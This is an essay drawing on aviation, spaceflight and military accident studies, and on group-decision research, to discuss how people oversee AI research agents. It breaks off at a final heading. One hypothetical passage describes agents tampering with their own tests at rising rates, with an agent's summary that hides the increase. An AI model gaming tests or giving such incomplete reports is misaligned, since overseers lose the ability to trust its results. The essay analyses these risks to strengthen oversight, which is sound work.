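A flight computer can change its behaviour without an order from either pilot. The same input has different effects in different *modes*, so pilots who lose track of the mode may take a reasonable action and get the wrong result. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, discuss a crash at Bangalore in which a pilot selected a lower altitude while the plane was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude. Because the plane was so close to that target, the selection also switched the automation to a mode that idled the engines and maintained speed by descending. The crew found out ten seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover.

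Sarter and Woods then put 20 airline pilots through an hour-long scenario in a Boeing 737 trainer. Fourteen had experience flying the 737, and six were finishing their training on it. Most managed the routine tasks well. But when the researchers asked how they would abandon a take-off at 40 knots, 16 left out disconnecting the automatic throttle, which would otherwise have pushed the power back up after they reduced it. Three of the 16 realized the omission when prompted. One of the four who got it right was following what he thought was standard procedure and did not know the reason for it. Some pilots took several minutes to notice that a guidance signal had failed, even though they were looking directly at the instrument it had disappeared from.

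These counts are not error rates for real flights, because answering a question is easier in some ways than aborting a take-off and harder in others. But they do show that pilots could use a system competently every day without understanding how it would behave in an unusual case. AI agents have similar modes. An agent may have permission to edit files or only to read them, and may be working on a copy or on the live system. A researcher who is mistaken about the agent's mode can damage an experiment with an otherwise sensible instruction.

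*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why better automation makes it harder for a person to take over when something goes wrong. It considers industrial plants where a computer runs the process, with a human operator as backup. The designer automates whatever is easy to specify and leaves the rest to the operator, who gets less practice than before but must handle the most difficult moments. Manual skill fades without use, and so does knowledge of the process, which people build up by acting on it and seeing what happens.

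Even an expert needs a current picture of the process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to step in suddenly has no such preparation. Monitoring the automation doesn't replace it, because people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, since they can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

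The last difficulty Bainbridge describes is the closest to that of overseeing AI research. If an organization uses a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the person has no good way to judge whether a particular decision is right, and can at most judge whether it looks acceptable.

People also tend to check less when a machine offers an answer. *Automation bias* is the use of automated cues instead of looking for information oneself. It leads to errors of omission, when people miss something because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, when they follow the machine although other evidence contradicts it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reports an experiment in which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students fly a basic simulator, half of them with an automated aid. The students with the aid had a far lower response rate than those with only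 the instruments.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested professional pilots and found that holding them accountable for their decisions had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but this finding came from a later analysis of the data, and careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites Mosier's work as evidence that accountability helps, but the results are more mixed. An organization that puts a researcher's name on an agent's output should therefore not count on more careful reading.

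### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 with 228 people on board was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had gone to rest and left two copilots in charge. Ice crystals then blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The table is based on the final report that BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, published in July 2012.

| Time | Aircraft's systems | Pilots |
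|---|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | The computers detect that the measured speeds disagree. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnect, and the controls lose their protection against stalling. | The pilot flying takes over and pulls the nose up. |
| 02:10:16 | Messages list the consequences of the fault. None gives the cause. | The other copilot says "we've lost the speeds", reads out messages, then notices the climb and asks several times for a descent. |
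| 02:10:36 | The left-hand speed display is right again, at 223 knots. | The pilot flying has lowered the nose somewhat, but the plane is still climbing. |
| 02:10:51 | The stall warning begins to sound continuously. | The pilot flying applies full thrust and pulls the nose up. The other copilot is trying to call the captain. |
| About 02:11:06 | All three speed displays agree, at 185 knots. | Neither copilot mentions the stall warning. |
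| 02:11:42 | The plane is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. The speed readings become invalid and the stall warning stops. | The captain returns. The copilots tell him they have lost control. |
| About 02:12:17 | The readings become valid and the warning starts again. | The pilot flying has just lowered the nose. |
| 02:14:28 | The recording ends. | |

Everyone on board died. The crew recognized within eleven seconds that the plane had lost its airspeed readings, but neither copilot called for the procedure for that fault. Both had practised it in a simulator some months earlier, but without the stream of messages they faced in flight. The computers had already detected the inconsistency that would have explained those messages, but no display showed it.

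By 02:11:06 all three displays showed the same valid speed again, but the crew had no good way of knowing that they could trust it. They also had no direct reading of the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, which determines whether the wing stalls. The stall warning used that angle, but the computers rejected the angle readings whenever measured speed fell below 60 knots. Pulling the nose up could therefore silence the warning, and pushing it down, which was the right thing to do, could bring the warning back. BEA found that at least twice, the pilot flying responded to the renewed warning by pulling up.

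The green bars that show a pilot where to steer had also disappeared from the display and come back, and at times they indicated a climb. BEA thinks the pilot flying probably followed them, and may have feared that the plane was going too fast. This account is partly a reconstruction, because the recorder did not store what his display showed.

The other copilot was more experienced and did notice the climb. He asked for a descent without naming an altitude or a nose angle, took a small correction as a sign that the problem was being handled, and went back to looking for the fault. The captain came in 97 seconds after the autopilot had disconnected, so he had missed the events that would have explained the instrument readings. He would have had to ask the copilots about them, and there was no time. He was like Bainbridge's operator who arrives without the half-hour of preparation.

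Better piloting could have saved the plane in the first minute, and BEA does not excuse the crew's handling. But it also found that other crews had doubted stall warnings in similar incidents, and concluded that training and cockpit design did not reliably produce the response that the safety rules assumed. On the Boeing 737 MAX, the gap in pilots' knowledge began earlier, because they had not learned about a system that could push the nose down.

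### When the second pilot does not speak up

Air France 447 was an extreme case of a common failure. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) examined 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the board had cited the crew's actions. It identified 302 errors, 70 of which were failures to monitor or challenge another crew member's error. These failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents. According to Sumwalt's *Inadequate Monitoring and Cross-checking*, 76% of them involved missing something that had helped cause the accident.

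Because the NTSB chose accidents in which crews had made mistakes, the study cannot show how often monitoring fails on ordinary flights or how often it prevents an accident. Investigators also could not tell whether a pilot had failed to notice an error or had noticed it and said nothing. Those failures need different remedies. A clearer display might help a pilot notice an error, but it would do little for a junior pilot who is reluctant to correct a captain.

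Reluctance to speak up seems to have mattered. The captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents, and more than half of the first officers were in their first year in the job. The error that most often went unchallenged was a captain's failure to do something the situation called for, such as breaking off an approach. With an omission, the other pilot has no particular moment at which to object. In 11 of the 15 accidents for which the information was available, the two pilots were on their first day of flying together, but without figures for ordinary flights it is hard to know how unusual that was.

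Airlines' main response has been *crew resource management*, which trains crews to share information, divide tasks and challenge one another. Its effect on accidents is hard to establish. Salas, Burke and colleagues (2001), in *Team Training in the Skies*, reviewed 58 published accounts and found that trainees generally liked the courses, learned from them and changed their behaviour, but could not determine whether the training had made flying safer. In 1997 GAO, the US Congress's audit office, looked at 169 accidents involving major airlines from 1983 to 1995. Pilots' performance had contributed to about 30%, and in at least a third of those the crew had not applied the training's principles correctly. The training therefore did not always work, but accident records leave out the flights on which it prevented an accident. On Air France 447 both copilots were willing to cooperate, but BEA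 found that their coordination broke down once neither understood the situation.

### Evidence that skills fade

Bainbridge's argument about lost skill rested mostly on studies of industrial operators. Two recent studies test something similar with AI. In one, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar code library with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group finished the task about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. Bodkin and colleagues report that Shen and Tamkin concluded AI use had impaired conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging.

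These programmers had never acquired the skill, but the doctors in the second study were experienced. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648. This was not a randomized trial, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed too. Still, a fall of about a fifth within months is faster than one would expect in people who had each done thousands of these procedures.

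The programmers' result may matter more to research groups in the long run, because it is relevant to supervisors who would start without the skill, like plotters who have never taken a bearing. People who already have the skill may also be losing practice. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

### What research groups can borrow

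Explicit callouts carry over well if they include the values. Hutchins notes that pilots may answer the checklist with "set and cross-checked" alone, or add the speeds they have set. The agent's summary in the two-point example was like the first answer, because it did not name the sources of the new data. Agents should also announce mode changes, such as switching from a test copy to the live system, and the person in charge should confirm them before the work continues.

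A designated monitor, like the evaluator on some ships, is also worth having, but the 1994 study suggests that assigning the role achieves little by itself. The monitor needs enough authority to stop a senior colleague's project. Research also takes far longer than a landing, and nobody can watch an agent's log for eight hours, so the monitor should have active work to do, such as recomputing one important number from the raw data.

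Practice without automation is probably the most neglected of the three. Bainbridge suggested having operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or train in a simulator. A research group could have people reproduce a small experiment each month without agents, or find a fault that a colleague has planted in a copy of the code. The faults should vary, because Air France's copilots had rehearsed the right emergency in such a tidy form that they didn't recognize the real one. This practice visibly reduces output, and its benefit appears only when something breaks.

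Research groups can also usually stop the work, which the copilots could not do. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and inexpensive, and pausing a training run costs little compared with letting a bad one finish. Once the work has stopped, people can take a day to understand the situation, which the captain had no time to do.

Other cockpit methods depend on the task being short and familiar. A speed card works because engineers worked out the right speeds for each weight before the airline bought the plane, and the five-knot callout works because the crew knows the target speed before the approach begins. A research group can set similar limits on what a run may cost or how many files an agent may change, but it can't set them for a new finding whose correct value nobody knows.

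## How organizations lose warnings between specialties

The copilots of Air France 447 sat next to each other, but in a large organization, the person who notices something odd may work in a different city, and for a different company, from the person who could explain it. Investigators have documented several accidents in which someone had the missing fact, or good reason to worry, while there was still time to act.

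### A unit error on the way to Mars

NASA launched *Mars Climate Orbiter*, a weather satellite for Mars, in December 1998. Lockheed Martin built the spacecraft and operated it from Denver. Navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California, which runs NASA's planetary missions, worked out its path.

Sunlight pressing on the Mars Climate Orbiter's lopsided solar panel slowly turned the craft. Flywheels absorbed the turning, and small thrusters fired periodically so that the flywheels could slow down. Each firing also nudged the craft off its path, so Lockheed Martin's software calculated the push and put it in a file for the navigators. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the specification required newton-seconds, but the file gave pound-seconds. One pound-second is 4.45 newton-seconds, so if a firing delivered 44.5 newton-seconds,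 the file showed 10, and the navigators' software read that as 10 newton-seconds.

Each error was small, but the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. Engineers had planned to flip the spacecraft once a day to cancel the effect of sunlight. They later dropped the flip, and nobody told the navigators.

In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, Leveson reports the software developers' explanation of the error. They had reused a program from an earlier Mars mission. One of its equations included the conversion factor of 4.45, but no comment clearly identified it. Because the new spacecraft had thrusters of a different size, the developers replaced that equation with one from the manufacturer, which was in pounds, and lost the conversion. An acceptance test then compared the program's output with a hand calculation that contained the same mistake, so the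 two agreed. Leveson also mentions a competing account by the journalist James Oberg, in which JPL never specified the units.

The navigators noticed a problem in April 1999, within a week of starting to use the files. They could tell that the figures understated the firings, but not by how much. They tracked the craft's speed by the Doppler shift of its radio signal, which shows only motion towards or away from Earth, but the thrusters pushed mostly sideways. Their main measurement therefore barely registered the error, as happens to the *Palau*'s crew when the ship and its landmarks lie on one circle. The spacecraft was also calculating each push in the right units and radioing the results to Earth, but the navigators did not learn this until long after launch.

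The navigators raised their doubts by email instead of filing them under JPL's formal anomaly procedure, which some of the project's staff did not understand. In the last week, their estimate of how close the craft would come to Mars fell from the planned 226 kilometres to between 150 and 170. An hour before arrival, the estimate was as low as 110 kilometres, still above the 80 at which the craft could survive. The team discussed an extra course correction, but nobody had tested one or decided what would justify it. Later calculations put the true height at 57 kilometres. The navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the firings four days after the loss, and the factor of 4.45 was discovered two days later.

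The same conversation might have taken longer in April, before the loss of the spacecraft made it urgent, but there would still have been five months for it. The Space Review blames managers who would not respond until the navigators could "prove the probe was off course". NASA's investigators put more weight on poor preparation and on the navigators' failure to get their concerns across. Both accounts could be right. The navigators could measure motion in only one direction and couldn't prove much about the others, so asking them for proof amounted to deciding to carry on.

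Many numbers in AI research could go wrong in this way. Researchers measure how well a language model predicts text by its *loss*, where lower is better, and they may express it in nats or bits (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Suppose an agent rewrites the evaluation code and passes a loss of 2.0 nats to a planning tool that takes bits. The model will appear much better than it is, because its loss in bits is actually 2.89. If the same agent also writes the test, it may repeat the mistake there. A figure from a separately written program would expose the mistake, as the spacecraft's own data could have done for the navigators.

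### How the warnings about *Challenger* weakened

Oberg sees the same misplaced burden of proof in the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986, when managers challenged engineers to show that the launch was unsafe. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments of the shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas had damaged the rings on several earlier flights. The forecast for the launch was about 26°F (−3°C), and engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that cold rubber would not seal properly. Thiokol first advised in writing against launching below 53°F. After NASA managers objected, Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice, although their engineers still opposed the launch. A joint failed, and all seven crew members died.

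NASA had a four-level review to catch such problems. Contractors certified their own parts in writing at Level IV. Project managers reviewed the certificates at Level III, the shuttle program manager at Level II, and the head of space flight at Level I. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the review had followed procedure, but that its several inches of paperwork did not mention the O-rings. O-ring damage had led to a formal restriction on launching, which Lawrence Mulloy, the Level III manager for the boosters, waived for six flights in a row. Nobody at Level I or II knew about the restriction or the waivers, although Mulloy testified that he had told everyone.

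Two managers also understood the same warning differently. In a conference call on the evening before the launch, deputy manager Judson Lovingood heard Thiokol recommend a delay and thought Level II should know. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, was on the same call but heard only questions that needed looking into. Reinartz told the Commission that he himself had decided not to take the matter to Level II.

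The best-known study of the accident is sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The book rejects the popular account that managers under pressure knowingly overrode their engineers, as Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision* explains. Vaughan uses the term *structural secrecy* for the way an organization's structure keeps people from knowing what their colleagues know, even when nobody is hiding anything. Specialists can't easily judge each other's work, and each level of management gets a shorter version of the information than the level below.

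Vaughan's other term, *normalization of deviance*, describes how people come to accept results they once considered abnormal. The engineers had not expected gas to damage the O-rings at all. When it did, they investigated, found a cause and made a repair, such as adding heat-resistant putty. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that the shuttle kept returning safely and NASA came to see the damage as an acceptable risk. Engineers then compared each new case with the last one instead of with the original design. Even Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who argued hardest against the launch, testified that he had been comfortable flying in normal conditions, "normal being within the data base we had".

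The Commission concluded that NASA's top managers would very probably have postponed the launch if they had known all the facts. Vaughan's account gives some reason to doubt this, because the O-ring history would have reached those managers together with the engineers' own past explanations of why the damage was tolerable. The managers might have needed someone to tell them that those explanations did not cover a launch this cold. Thiokol's engineers believed this but had too little data to show it.

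In February 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, and its crew of seven, after foam from the fuel tank struck a wing during launch. Foam had hit shuttles many times before without disaster. While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage with a model called Crater, which was based on tests with much smaller debris. In the heading of their summary slide for managers, they wrote that test data indicated "conservatism", meaning a margin of safety. Near the bottom, they listed the foam's volume as 1,920 cubic inches, against 3 cubic inches in the tests, which made the foam 640 times larger. The official report's chapter on the parallels with *Challenger* supports Vaughan's theory, but *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes that Vaughan largely wrote that chapter, so it isn't independent confirmation.

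A similar sequence could occur between the people who test an AI model and the people who decide to release it. In a hypothetical case, a company's agents tamper with their own tests in 0.5% of runs. The safety team investigates, adjusts the training and accepts the tampering that remains. The rate rises to 1% in the next model and 2% in the one after that, and each increase has a plausible explanation. An agent then condenses forty pages of results into one page, which describes the tampering as a "known issue, similar to previous model". That description is accurate but omits the fourfold increase across the three models. The company could guard against this by setting a limit before the first test, reporting each result against it, and stating the conditions under which the model has been tested. Results from ten-minute tasks may be as poor a guide to a week of unsupervised work as Crater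 was to the effect of a large piece of foam.

### Two helicopters over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. The fighters were patrolling a no-fly zone that protected Kurdish refugees in northern Iraq. An AWACS radar plane was there to track all aircraft. One of its controllers knew the helicopters had entered the zone, though apparently not how far. The fighter pilots believed there were no friendly helicopters in the zone.

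*The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* (Leveson, Allen and Storey) describes a series of safeguards that should have prevented the attack.

| Safeguard | Why it did not work |
|---|---|
| Fighters sweep the zone before other aircraft enter | The helicopters had an official exemption, and nobody had told the fighter pilots. |
| Aircraft transmit a code that identifies them as friendly | The helicopter crews did not know that the zone had its own code. A second code produced a friendly reply for about a second and then none. |
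| Pilots can talk by radio | The helicopters were on another frequency, and their radios were incompatible with the fighters' anti-jamming mode. |
| AWACS controllers hand each flight over to a colleague when it enters the zone | They did not do this for helicopters. |
| Fighter pilots identify the target by sight | They had trained on pictures of Black Hawks taken from the ground, without the extra fuel tanks that these two carried. |
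| A commander on the AWACS approves any attack | The lead pilot did not wait for approval. |

Investigators never fully explained why the second code failed. Leveson and colleagues report that GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review of the military investigations, cites an Air Force analysis that concluded the fighters should have received a reply whatever code the helicopters were using.

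Several of the other failures began as reasonable arrangements. The helicopters made frequent short trips to a town just inside the zone, so handing them over and back each time seemed a waste of effort. But on the day of the accident, they flew on towards Irbil, deep inside the zone. Keeping them on the outside frequency was meant as a safety measure, because their radios were older. It would have worked if the fighter pilots had been ordered to turn off the anti-jamming mode for Black Hawks, as they were for various other aircraft.

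Scott Snook, an Army officer with a doctorate in organizational behaviour, studied the shootdown in *Friendly Fire* (2000) and called the underlying process *practical drift*. The book's publisher, Princeton University Press, quotes the definition as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". In Snook's account, each unit adapts the rules to its own daily work. This does little harm while the units seldom depend on one another, and often makes them more efficient. When they suddenly have to depend on one another, each acts as though the others were still following the written plan.

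Leveson and colleagues dispute part of this account. Snook linked the missed handover to a broken computer terminal, which had separated two controllers who normally sat side by side. They reply that the controllers did not hand over helicopters even when they sat together. On Snook's account, the system depended on informal contact, much like the small favours that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI now ask of agents instead of colleagues. The reply implies that friendly conversation would have been a poor substitute for a rule about helicopters. The objection seems sound about the formal handover, although Leveson and colleagues accept that the controllers may have talked more about nearby aircraft when they sat together.

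The commander of the operation wrongly assumed that every squadron received the helicopters' schedule, because he flew F-16 fighters himself and saw it at his squadron's briefings. The F-16 squadron's leader had gone out of his way to obtain it because his pilots sometimes flew low. The F-15 squadron had no such missions and had never asked for it. A research director who sits in with one careful team could easily make the same mistake about the others.

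In an AI company, drift might start with small experiments. One team lets its agents skip the register of data sources for quick tests, since the results never leave the team. Another team's agents assume that everything in the shared storage is on the register. This causes no trouble for a year, until someone uses an unregistered dataset from a quick test in a large training run. Agents that read each other's notes could spread such a shortcut in days, and new agents would learn it from the notes as the normal way to work. Comparing the logs with the written procedure every month or so would reveal the drift, but someone would also have to decide whether to change the practice or the procedure. In the controllers' case, adding a rule for long helicopter flights would have been better than banning the shortcut.

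### How MCAS grew on the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward, and they tend to push the nose up further when it is already high. To counteract this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which brought the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail.

In the original design, MCAS acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It required both a high angle of attack and a high g-force, and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, flight tests showed that the plane also needed help at low speed, near a stall. G-forces are not high in that situation, so Boeing's engineers removed the g-force requirement. The stabilizer also has less effect at low speed, so they raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Each change made sense for the problem at hand, but together they meant that one faulty angle-of-attack sensor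 could trigger a large nose-down movement soon after take-off, and that MCAS could repeat it five seconds after the pilots had corrected it. That happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 346 people died.

Boeing had assessed what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake, and assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and respond within seconds. The NTSB reviewed this work in September 2019 and found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the stabilizer's movement but not the sensor fault that might cause it. A real fault also set off a stall warning and messages about unreliable speed and altitude, so the crews faced much more confusion than the test pilots had.

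Even inside the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), only some officials knew about the redesign. According to Boeing's 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing staff told the FAA officials who assessed the plane's airworthiness that MCAS now worked at low speeds. The FAA group that set pilot training requirements did not know this and agreed to leave MCAS out of them. The settlement states that two Boeing pilots deceived this group, though a jury acquitted the only one prosecutors charged. An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found in October 2019 that the certification documents contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function. The information was spread over many documents, so a reviewer could approve one without seeing how the changes combined.

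This could happen even more easily where agents propose dozens of small code changes a day. Suppose a team approves a program that runs once and deletes training examples that two detectors both flag as faulty. Because the second detector is slow, an agent later changes the program to delete an example when either detector flags it. Another agent schedules the program to run every night. A reviewer reads both changes and finds a few correct lines in each. But the risk assessment still describes the original program, and a single bad detector can now remove a little more of the data every night. The team needs a rule that certain changes, such as giving a program more power or removing one of its conditions, reopen the assessment of the whole program. A list of such changes would probably be short enough for an automatic check to enforce.

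### Can organizations prevent such accidents?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people run them. The book grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow identified two properties that are dangerous in combination. In a system with *interactive complexity*, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't readily see. In a system with *tight coupling*, events follow one another quickly and leave little room to intervene. When a system has both, small failures combine faster than people can understand them. Perrow called the resulting accidents *normal* because they follow from the system's structure, even if they are rare.

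Perrow also thought that such systems make contradictory demands on management. Because they are complex, they need people on the spot who can investigate and improvise, but because they are tightly coupled, they also need people to obey a central plan immediately. He argued that an organization can't train the same people to do both.

A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied organizations that seemed to keep warnings from getting lost. Their work became known as high-reliability research. On US aircraft carriers, they watched crews launch and land jets on a crowded deck with very few serious accidents, although many of the sailors were about twenty years old and much of the crew changed every year. In *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (1991), La Porte and Paula Consolini report that crews followed rank in routine periods. When the pace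 rose, people deferred to whoever knew most about the immediate problem, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing.

In *Collective Mind in Organizations* (1993), Karl Weick and Karlene Roberts used the term *heedful interrelating* for what they thought held these crews together. Each person acts with a picture of the joint task in mind and adjusts to how others' work fits into it. A crew could have skilled members and still lack this. By that standard, Lockheed Martin's programmers and JPL's navigators were competent but did not interrelate heedfully, since neither group knew much about what the other was doing with the file.

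The two schools argued directly in 1994, after Scott Sagan had sided with Perrow in his study of nuclear weapons and warned that extra safeguards can create new dangers. Perrow replied to the high-reliability researchers that their organizations had unusual advantages, including generous funding and constant practice with quick feedback, and that air traffic control had become safer partly by reducing complexity and coupling. He also thought the researchers paid too little attention to power, since the people who set production targets are seldom the ones at risk. La Porte answered that critics had misrepresented his group, which had never claimed that good organization could rule out accidents, only that some organizations did far better than theory predicted, at considerable cost. On this reading, the two sides disagree more about how reassuring the facts are than about the facts themselves.

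The theory is also hard to test, because people can classify an accident after the event to suit either side. Leveson finds aspects of a normal accident in all five spacecraft losses in that study, including *Mars Climate Orbiter*. But the orbiter's navigators had five months between the first sign of trouble and the arrival at Mars, so the system was hardly tightly coupled. NASA could also have waited for a warmer day to launch *Challenger*, and Perrow did not count its loss as a normal accident, because a known part failed after engineers had warned about it.

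Most AI research has slack of this kind, so Perrow's argument that accidents are inevitable is weaker there than in a reactor. But an organization can lose that slack through its own choices. If agents pass results directly to other agents, and a finding in the morning changes a training run by the afternoon, the work becomes more tightly coupled even if no one decided that it should. High-reliability research is only moderately reassuring here, because carrier crews, like the *Palau*'s navigators, repeat familiar operations, while a research group may replace its most capable agents several times a year, before anyone has learned their habits.

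### The trouble with studying only disasters

Like the NTSB's study of crew errors, accident inquiries leave out the days when nothing went wrong. An official familiar with the Black Hawk investigations counted more than 130 mistakes, but nobody has counted the mistakes on days when the helicopters returned safely. Engineers on successful missions presumably also sent worried emails that nobody followed up, and most of the problems they worried about never happened.

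NASA made an unusual attempt to correct for this in its *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000), which compared three failed missions, including *Mars Climate Orbiter*, with three successful ones. Some of the contrasts look convincing. The orbiter and its sister craft, a lander that also failed, together cost about $190 million to develop, slightly less than the successful *Pathfinder* lander alone. The team judged them underfunded by at least 30%. But *Deep Space 1*, one of the successes, also had an inexperienced project manager, too little margin, and only partial adherence to sound engineering principles. If it had failed, an inquiry would surely have listed all of these among the causes. The team credits the mission's success to help from senior managers and to NASA's willingness to trim the mission's goals and delay the launch by several months. That may be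 correct, but six missions are too few to establish it, and the assessors knew the outcomes in advance.

High-reliability research has the opposite problem, since researchers picked organizations with good records, and some of those records may be partly due to luck. AI research groups could do better than either approach because they run so many experiments and can tolerate most of their failures. They could take a random sample of finished projects and have someone list every doubt that a person or agent recorded along the way, before checking which results held up. This would show how often people ignore warnings when nothing goes wrong, which accident reports leave out.

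## Why groups fail to combine what their members know

In several of those accidents, the people who held the missing facts never discussed them together before the decision. A meeting might not have been enough, because psychologists have found in experiments since the 1980s that groups are bad at combining what their members know, even when everyone is in the same room. Groups of AI agents have much the same difficulty.

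A *hidden profile* is a decision problem whose right answer becomes clear only when a group combines facts that different members hold. Suppose three researchers must choose between two training datasets, and every fact in the table matters equally.

| Who knows it | In favour of dataset A | In favour of dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| All three | It is cheap. It is large. It is ready to use. It worked well last year. | Its licence is clear. |
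| Only the data engineer | | It has fewer duplicates. It has fewer wrong answers. |
| Only the statistician | | It covers more subjects. Its sources are more varied. |
| Only the safety researcher | | It has less personal information. It has less harmful text. |
| Number of facts each person knows | 4 | 3 |
| Number of facts the group knows | 4 | 7 |

All three researchers arrive preferring A, although the group's combined knowledge favours B. If they vote immediately, A wins unanimously. They agree because they have all seen the same four points in A's favour, though a manager would probably find the agreement of three specialists reassuring.

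In the original experiment, reported in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose between three fictional candidates for student body president. The best candidate had eight attributes that other students had rated as desirable, and the other two had four each. When everyone read the full profiles, 83% of 18 groups chose the best candidate. In another 38 groups, each member saw only two of that candidate's eight desirable attributes, and a different two from everyone else in the group. The members of each group together still had all the information, but only 18% of these groups chose the best candidate.

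Discussion strengthened the initial bias. In the version where everyone's partial information favoured the same weaker candidate, 61% of students preferred that candidate before the discussion and 75% did afterwards, even though the experimenters had told them that their information might differ. The "best" candidate was only the one whose attributes other students had rated highly, so a group could reasonably have disagreed. But such disagreement can't explain the gap between 83% and 18%, because Stasser and Titus assigned students to the conditions at random.

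A 2012 meta-analysis of 65 later studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod confirmed the pattern. Groups facing a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the solution than groups with full information. Groups also mentioned more of the facts that everyone knew than of the facts that only some members knew, by a margin of two standard deviations.

### Why shared facts dominate

Part of the explanation is probability. Stasser and Titus point out that people mention only some of what they know, so a fact is more likely to come up if more people know it. Suppose each member of a group of four has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that only one person knows has a 30% chance of coming up, while a fact that all four know has a chance of 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. In a group of eight, a fact that everyone knows has a 94% chance of coming up, but the chance for a fact that only one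 person knows is still 30%.

People also tend to recall and mention facts that support the option they already prefer, partly because they feel expected to argue for it. In the example, the statistician prefers A and so has little reason to mention B's wider coverage. Even sharing all the facts may not be enough, because people judge new information in light of their existing view. Experiments that isolated this effect suggest that almost half of groups would still miss the answer after hearing everything relevant.

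In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more time on shared facts, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. A meeting's chair therefore doesn't need to stop people from repeating what everyone knows, as long as there is time to discuss what only some of them know.

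Asking people before the meeting to recall what they know helps, according to the psychology article *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*. It also reports that groups share more when their members disagree. In the 1985 experiment, however, disagreement between supporters of the two weaker candidates did not help. The seven groups that overcame their partial information all happened to include at least two people who preferred the best candidate from the start. Appointing a devil's advocate has improved decisions in some experiments but also increased personal conflict, and the benefit may be smaller when the hidden profile is strong.

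Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012), in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, argue that a group has to discuss and process its information more intensively and with less bias. The three researchers could start with little effort by each writing down everything they know about both datasets before anyone states a preference. Together, the lists would contain six facts in B's favour that only one researcher each had known.

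### Knowing who knows what

People who work together for a long time learn who knows what, so they don't all have to remember everything. The psychologist Daniel Wegner called this *transactive memory*. A data engineer who knows that the statistician has studied the coverage of both datasets can ask about it even if the statistician doesn't think to mention it.

*Group composition and decision making*, by Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, reports an experiment in which small groups used clues to solve a crime. When everyone had the same clues, groups of strangers were the most likely to identify the culprit. When each member had some unique clues, groups that included people who knew each other did better, because they pooled their information while strangers tended to aggregate their views. This fits the idea of transactive memory, though friends may also simply be more willing to speak up.

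When someone leaves a team, the team loses that person's knowledge, and the remaining members' sense of whom to ask goes out of date. The replacement may be just as skilled, but neither the replacement nor the team knows what the other knows. An AI agent that starts each task without memory of the last is in the replacement's position every time. A researcher can't go back to the agent that cleaned the data unless someone has kept its context or notes, because a new session of the same model has the same skills but hasn't seen the same files.

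Agents have one advantage here, because copies of the same model differ mainly in their instructions and in what they have read, and software can record both exactly. A searchable index of which agent read which files could be more reliable than a colleague's memory. Agents can also write what they learn in a shared database, as they did in the Fermat project, but someone still has to think to look there.

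### Hidden profiles in groups of AI agents

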